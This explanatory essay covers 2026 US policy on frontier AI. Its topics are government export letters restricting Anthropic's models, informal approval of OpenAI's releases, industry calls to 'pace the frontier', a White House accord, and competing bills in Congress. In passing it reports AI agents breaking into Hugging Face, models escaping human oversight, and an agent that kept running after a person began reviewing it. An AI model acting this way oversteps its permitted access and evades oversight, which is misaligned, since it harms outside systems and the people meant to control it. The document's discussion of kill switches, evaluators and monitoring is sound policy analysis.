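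The two sides had partly switched roles. Anthropic was now arguing that a danger was small, while Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process, and this process was not transparent.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised to let federal testers examine future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for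 rating how serious jailbreaks are (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

For 18 days the directive had restricted the use of a model inside the company that made it, which the June order did not attempt. Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that applying such a rule to every developer might even make frontier development illegal, because so many of the researchers are foreign. But the restriction was based on nationality, so Anthropic's American staff could still use the models to help build the next one.

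### How approval works in practice

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the government came to approve releases without a licensing law. The company showed officials the model and its launch plans in advance. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick told Altman he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

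Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback on them. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners, Quartz (2026) reported. Meanwhile, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

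A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the June order, but a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

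In practice, a developer could release a model without permission, but it risked an export letter that might force it to withdraw the model the same day. Sacks had been right in May that voluntary testing could turn into something like licensing. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A company that officials turned down had no published standard to cite and no established way to appeal.

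The testing process became more formal over the summer but no more public. Officials completed the testing framework on schedule by 1 August and briefed selected companies three days later, but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that the framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. In the autumn the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement it made in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

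Secrecy about the hacking tests is reasonable, because attackers and developers could prepare for a published test. It is harder to justify secrecy about who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it.

The White House also became more involved in the testing. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it worked to secure US systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request could delay one of the few independent checks on what American officials conclude. By November the White House had asked staff at the testing center, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills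 yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's "current approach".

Requiring approval for releases has little effect on automated research, because a company can use an unreleased model internally without approval. A delay could even extend the period when the developer's own researchers have a better model than anyone else.

### Security against speed

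The restrictions divided Trump's allies. Sacks had defended the June directive, saying the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei failed to cooperate. But when officials then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, he wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to favor innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He may have accepted the first restriction as an exception for an uncooperative company and objected only when restrictions started to look like a general policy. His long quarrel with Anthropic may also have made the first one easier to accept.

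Investors had more immediate worries. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the change "hugely bearish", because AI companies are worth less if officials can delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but found it hard to build a business around a "moving target".

On the other side, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter in May urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% favored testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, but some bias in the questions probably wouldn't explain majorities that large.

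Officials who agreed on the need for security still fought over who should run it. Bessent and his allies thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was not acting urgently enough, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to lead the testing. Lutnick, whose standing in the White House had been weak, gained influence by signing the letter to Anthropic.

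Chinese progress made it harder to decide whether to hold back American models. In April, Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted that Chinese models anyone could download would match Mythos's hacking skills a year or more after other companies' models did. Axios reported that by late June two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those results were right, holding back an American model would keep its hacking skills from attackers only briefly, though defenders could still use that time to repair their software.

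The framework that officials finished in August would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would help American developers compete with China's cheap open models. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing a dangerous model before release matters more if the model is open than if a company can switch it off.

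### Whether forecasts of automated research played a part

The simplest explanation is that officials changed course because a model could find serious software flaws, and that forecasts of automated research had little influence. The June order supports this, since it covers models based only on their hacking ability. A source also told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability.

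The timing also suggests that claims about automated research were not the main reason for the controls. METR had warned the White House about automated research in March 2025, and Clark had given Congress a date for powerful AI that June, but neither led to controls on releases. Anthropic's report on self-improvement appeared after Trump had signed the order. Although the report came out eight days before the directive, Kessler attributed the directive to the risks of letting the model spread.

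The explanation fits the directive itself less well. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, hacking ability alone cannot explain why the government shut down only Anthropic's models. The suspected Chinese access, Amodei's reported refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily or the company's earlier fight with the Pentagon may have mattered more. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that a grudge against Anthropic was not the whole reason.

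Albergotti raised a different objection, that Anthropic had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously, and "the government was listening". Years of warnings may well have made officials quicker to believe Anthropic's warning about Mythos. That warning was also partly a forecast, because the company was predicting severe damage that had not happened. But it concerned an existing model, which the British institute could test within days, whereas nobody could test OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028.

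On balance, the evidence supports the explanation for the policy as a whole. But hacking and AI research both depend heavily on coding, so a review of the AI models that are best at hacking will often include those that are best at AI research, even though the June order does not call for testing their research ability. A developer could still train a model that is strong at AI research but has little skill at hacking, and the order would not cover it.

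## The companies' request for a way to slow down and the government's answer

On 28 July 2026, while officials in Washington were deciding who could use the newest models, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for a way to slow down their own work. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it.

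The signers asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of the work, without necessarily stopping it. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers did not say which tools they had in mind or how to tell when to use them.

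### Who signed

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's (2026) *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Five days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start a rival company.

Some of the signers led the research they were worried about. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

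Andrew Trask used staff counts from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those counts presumably include people in sales, law and other departments, so the shares among researchers were probably higher.

The signers also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop. The list is good evidence that many insiders took the risk seriously, but not that all of the more than one thousand signers expected an intelligence explosion.

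Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the wording far too mild. The statement opened by saying that AI's benefits were "not guaranteed". Soares answered that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shared some of his frustration but thought that too many people would have refused to sign a stronger statement. The mild wording also weakened the statement's effect in Washington because, as Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress observed, the signers had not given lawmakers conclusive evidence of the danger.

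### Why no company wanted to go first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its comparison from game theory. The dilemma can be illustrated with two developers who would both prefer a slower race. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers, while one that continues at full speed when its rival slows down can take the lead. Each is therefore better off continuing whatever the other does, and neither gets the slower race that both wanted. A way to check on rivals and penalize cheating would make it safer for each to slow down.

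A company can still stop briefly on its own. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. But OpenAI was dealing with an urgent fault in its own systems, and a company that is only worried about next year's models has less reason to pause alone.

Trump's first response was fairly open. Semafor reported that he had raised the possibility of further controls on AI development. It also described industry leaders as joining calls for a pause, which was more than the signers had asked for. On 4 August Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the request and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents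 "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should already be slowing the rate at which they made their models more capable. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

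He also thought the Hugging Face agents could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His claim about speed was stronger than Anthropic's published estimate from August, when the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, which gave his claim more support, but only for those tasks. His botnet warning was a personal worry for which he offered no calculation, but he gave a date, so it can be checked by September 2027.

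Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators, such as those from METR, work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to this arrangement without waiting for anyone else.

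The rest of the plan depended on developers in democratic countries agreeing on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and on their governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei also said he would use the extra time to study models' faults. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compared studying their faults then to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

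This is a good answer to people who ask what a slowdown is for. But it doesn't establish whether the faults of today's models resemble those of much more capable ones. If they don't, researchers might spend the two years fixing faults that the more capable models won't have.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the proposal. Trump and David Sacks rejected it the next day. The agreements between companies and between countries both needed the government's help, so Anthropic was left with the part it could carry out alone.

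Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but thought that was a reason to trust the industry less. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that applied equally to every company could help whichever one was ahead when the limit took effect. In his plan, Amodei reduced this problem by bringing in outside evaluators, but he did not propose that the leading company give up its lead.

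### Why rivals might need legal cover

Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The difficulty was probably antitrust law, which Geoff Penington of OpenAI had raised when he signed the July statement.

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products while the companies saved the money they would have spent competing. Cartels harm their customers in much the same way, whatever reason they give.

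Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work, but the Court did not accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition.

AI companies could face antitrust suits if they privately agree to slow down. A company that slows down on its own avoids this risk because it has made no agreement, and companies that obey a law requiring all of them to slow down are generally safe too. Congress could exempt such private agreements from antitrust law. The Justice Department could say that it did not intend to sue, but customers and smaller rivals still could. Agreeing on how to test a model would probably be less risky than agreeing on when to release one.

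The suspicion behind the law is reasonable here because the companies asking to coordinate are the largest in the field, and a private agreement could block new competitors as well as dangerous models. If the government wrote the limit or approved it in public, the companies would have legal protection and other people could object to the terms.

### China and the problem of checking

An agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei wanted the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the actions of a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country automates its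 research.

Some Chinese analysts had doubted Anthropic's motives since its June report on self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published on 17 June, linked the report to the company's plan to list its shares, filed three days before the report came out. The analysts thought the figures meant to show danger also advertised Anthropic's technical lead to investors. They noted that the company had released new models within a week of discussing a slowdown.

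This is close to what Sacks had said, and the analysts cited him. They are academics, so their reading is not the Chinese government's position. They also mistakenly wrote that skilled researchers typically need four to eight hours to match Claude's 52-fold speedup of training code. According to Anthropic, people need that long for a fourfold speedup, so the analysts greatly understated Claude's result.

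Their doubts about verification are harder to dismiss. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data center, and a better algorithm leaves no visible trace. Anthropic itself accepted that AI would be harder to check than nuclear weapons. The Fudan analysts added that several generations of models might appear while governments were still negotiating.

They also argued that thousands of startups and universities work on AI, too many for any agreement to cover. This matters less for automated research at the frontier, which requires more chips than most of those groups can afford. An agreement could be limited to the few organizations with enough computing power, although it could still miss a secret project.

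Automated research is probably harder to check than a large training run. A training run uses many chips for a long time, while research agents can run on the same chips that serve customers. An inspector would need to know what the chips were computing as well as how many there were.

Research from MIRI offers a possible way to check what developers report about their computing work. If a developer reports enough information, someone else can reproduce a model's internal calculations down to the last bit. An inspector could therefore rerun a small sample of the reported work and see whether the results matched. This might expose a developer that lied about what its declared chips were doing, but it would not find undeclared chips.

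China would also need a reason to agree. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei was proposing that both countries slow down while American export controls continued to hold China back. He wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he was not offering China an equal chance. Chinese leaders might still accept a limit if they feared losing control of AI themselves, but they would have little reason to accept one that only preserved an American lead.

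### The white paper of 28 September

Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, Jack Clark and others, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September, the day before the companies' chief executives met Trump. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that in one of the paper's scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. Hinton and his co-authors estimated that once AI could do research as well as experts, a single developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

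The authors wrote that limited computing power, long training runs, diminishing returns or difficulty automating some of the work could prevent the fastest scenarios. Olson wrote that self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, but also reported that the authors considered one far from certain.

Their argument for acting early doesn't require certainty. "Once an intelligence explosion begins", they wrote, "the window for action may close." They asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause certain AI work. Reporting and evaluation would be useful even if progress were slow. A power to pause is harder to justify on uncertain evidence because it could stop valuable work. Still, creating the power does less harm than using it too soon.

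The paper came out while the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has "four layers of controls and auditing", and accounts of it describe these commitments:

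- **Internal controls.** Companies adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor what their systems can do, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- **Outside review.** Independent auditors or evaluators examine the company's safety practices.
- **Board oversight.** Independent oversight at board level gives someone above the managers responsibility for safety.

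The White House added detail on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors may have to apply.

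None of the reported commitments limits automated research or requires a company to disclose how much of its research AI does. A company could include research ability among the capabilities it monitors, and an auditor with good enough access might notice that AI agents had taken over most of the research. But the accord as reported sets no limit on the pace of research for the auditor to check.

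The accord creates no legally binding rules and no regulator enforces it, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. After the June directive against Anthropic, companies might worry about that displeasure more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", so the White House kept the option of stricter rules.

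At the event, Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, executives could also ignore warnings from a new safety team. Board oversight is the commitment most likely to help, provided the team can take its warnings directly to the board.

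### Who checks the auditors and the government's testers

The accord's audits will be worth little if companies can hire undemanding auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms could do the audits. Her question is still a good one, because a company that pays its auditor can usually replace it. Accounting firms that audit public companies have the same conflict of interest, and the government deals with it partly by inspecting them.

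A government testing center could provide an independent check, but CAISSI's independence was in doubt by November because its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News. The White House has a political stake in the center's findings. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. If the center found a leading model unsafe, he might have to choose between keeping that promise and delaying the model. Officials could also use a finding that a model was dangerous against a company they disliked. The Commerce Department cited the center's risk assessment to defend its June directive against Anthropic, a company Trump had publicly fallen out with earlier that year.

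Informal reporting doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, and the White House may simply have wanted faster warnings about dangerous models. But informal instructions are hard for Congress or the courts to trace. If the government ordered a slowdown, the companies and China would need to believe it was acting on the testers' findings. Publishing the center's methods, with the dangerous details removed, and recording any White House request to change a conclusion would make that easier to believe.

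### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous part safely.

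Anthropic will delay training its latest AI model by at least six weeks, and longer if its safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

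Six weeks is a real concession in that race, but small compared with the acceleration he was worried about. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, the speedup METR estimated for well-specified tasks, it could stop all progress for six weeks and still achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what used to take 92. Anthropic's progress won't stop completely, because the delay applies only to pretraining and the company can keep improving its existing models.

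Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei considered the wait an experiment and might make it longer. Unlike the White House's release controls, the wait directly addresses a company's use of a new model to build its successor.

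The wait will slow research only modestly at first, because older models can keep working during those two weeks. It gives people time to test a new model before it helps develop the next one. But a fixed wait would slow research more if progress sped up. If a year's advances ever took four weeks, 14 days would equal half a year of progress at the old pace. The company would then have a much stronger reason to abandon the rule, and no law would stop it.

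Other changes would take more of Anthropic's staff time. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from improving models to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior research leaders. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse.

Anthropic had argued in June that a slowdown by one company would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Amodei explained acting alone as part of a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good safety practices to attract employees and customers. He told new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He also pointed out that soon after Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators, the White House accord recommended similar steps. The timing fits his theory, but it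 doesn't show that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation.

Amodei asked Congress to require such measures. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A legal speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

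A power to block training would cover models a company never intended to release. To use it well, officials would have to recognize a dangerous ability before a model had fully developed it, or stop training partway through. They would also need thresholds that companies could not avoid by splitting one large improvement into many small ones.

Amodei did not want a federal law to replace stricter state laws or protect companies from lawsuits. This makes it less plausible that he was trying to replace strong state laws with a weak national one. The proposal could still favor Anthropic, which can afford evaluators and auditors more easily than a small company can.

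Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, 11 days after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise is a reason to doubt that the delay was a heavy financial sacrifice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, but thought Anthropic's standards were still "woefully inadequate". He objected that the company was encouraging its competitors to race toward superintelligence while also urging them to be careful. Amodei acknowledged this tension. He wrote that being ahead gave Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerated the field. The day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

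## Bills in Congress to test, license or limit automated AI research

On 19 November 2026, three members of the House published the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would allow a legal speed limit on AI development. Eleven days later, Amodei asked Congress for such a limit. Neither the SAFE AI Act nor any other federal bill to test, license or limit frontier models is law. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

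### From a testing program to the FRONTIER Act

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced systems to join a testing program at the Energy Department. Companies that refused would have faced a ban on releasing their systems and a fine of at least $1 million a day.

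The Senate bill defined superintelligence partly by its potential to improve itself in ways that could get around human control, months before Anthropic published its figures on automated research. But the bill's ban on release would not have stopped a company from using an untested model in its own lab. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

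The House took up a much broader proposal in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Her decision, like the White House's order that month, seems to have been influenced more by an ability that people could test than by a forecast.

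The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would have overridden some state laws for three years and given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent legal basis and funding. CAISI would have evaluated frontier systems, but the standards it developed would have been voluntary (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

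Obernolte turned the draft's ideas on frontier AI into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which he introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill would have required developers to manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, submit to independent audits and publish model cards, which describe what a model can do. The requirements varied with the developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focused on "only the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

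On the same day, Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Clark about automated research a year earlier, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)). A switch would help with runaway research agents, but only if someone noticed the problem and decided to use it. In one OpenAI incident, an agent kept running for more than two hours after a person had started reviewing the run.

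### State laws and the September proposals

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress began to discuss stronger federal powers but still disagreed about whether states should give up theirs. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

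Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to oppose that trade. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and states to be free to go further. Citing recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, they also asked for independent evaluations before companies deployed models internally or externally. Of these requests, the evaluation before internal use is the most relevant to automated research, because a new model would have to pass it before the developer could use it to help build the next one.

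Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also called for legislation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published the day after Amodei's September essay, he wrote of AI experts and industry executives, "We must heed their call". He particularly liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, a main part of Amodei's plan. Schiff also wrote that AI was disrupting daily life faster than even the labs had believed possible. That underrates the companies' forecasts, since Amodei had predicted AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027.

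A bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

A ban on superintelligence prohibits an outcome, and a company may not know in advance which training run will produce it. If automated research progressed very fast, a model might become superintelligent before anyone had finished testing its predecessor. To enforce the ban, the new department would probably have to restrict the research leading to superintelligence, and it would face the same problems in defining and measuring that research as an agency that only wanted to slow it down.

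### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

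Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each company and its models periodically. The company could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

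Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The July FRONTIER Act would instead have required evaluators to get a license.

Hashim called the draft rigid because it overrode the main state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts. Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, and a company that expects such rapid change has good reason to want rules that an agency can update.

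Anthropic also had an understandable reason to want a court involved. In June the government had shut down its best models by letter, without publishing its evidence. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared having rules enforced against it more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. A judge could guard against an arbitrary order without such a one-sided test, for example by weighing the harm on both sides or by reviewing an emergency order after it took effect.

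Hashim said the draft had better security rules than the FRONTIER Act and included ways to handle the risks of automated research. Anthropic said the bill reflected policies the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that left stricter state laws in place.

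### The three proposals of December 2026

Three proposals led the debate by 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act draft from Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from Trahan and Obernolte's June draft. The three proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and what a model has to pass.

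| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Requirements | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
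| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a true licensing system, on 3 December. In his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". But the license would cover only a model's release, so a developer could keep its best research model in the lab without one.

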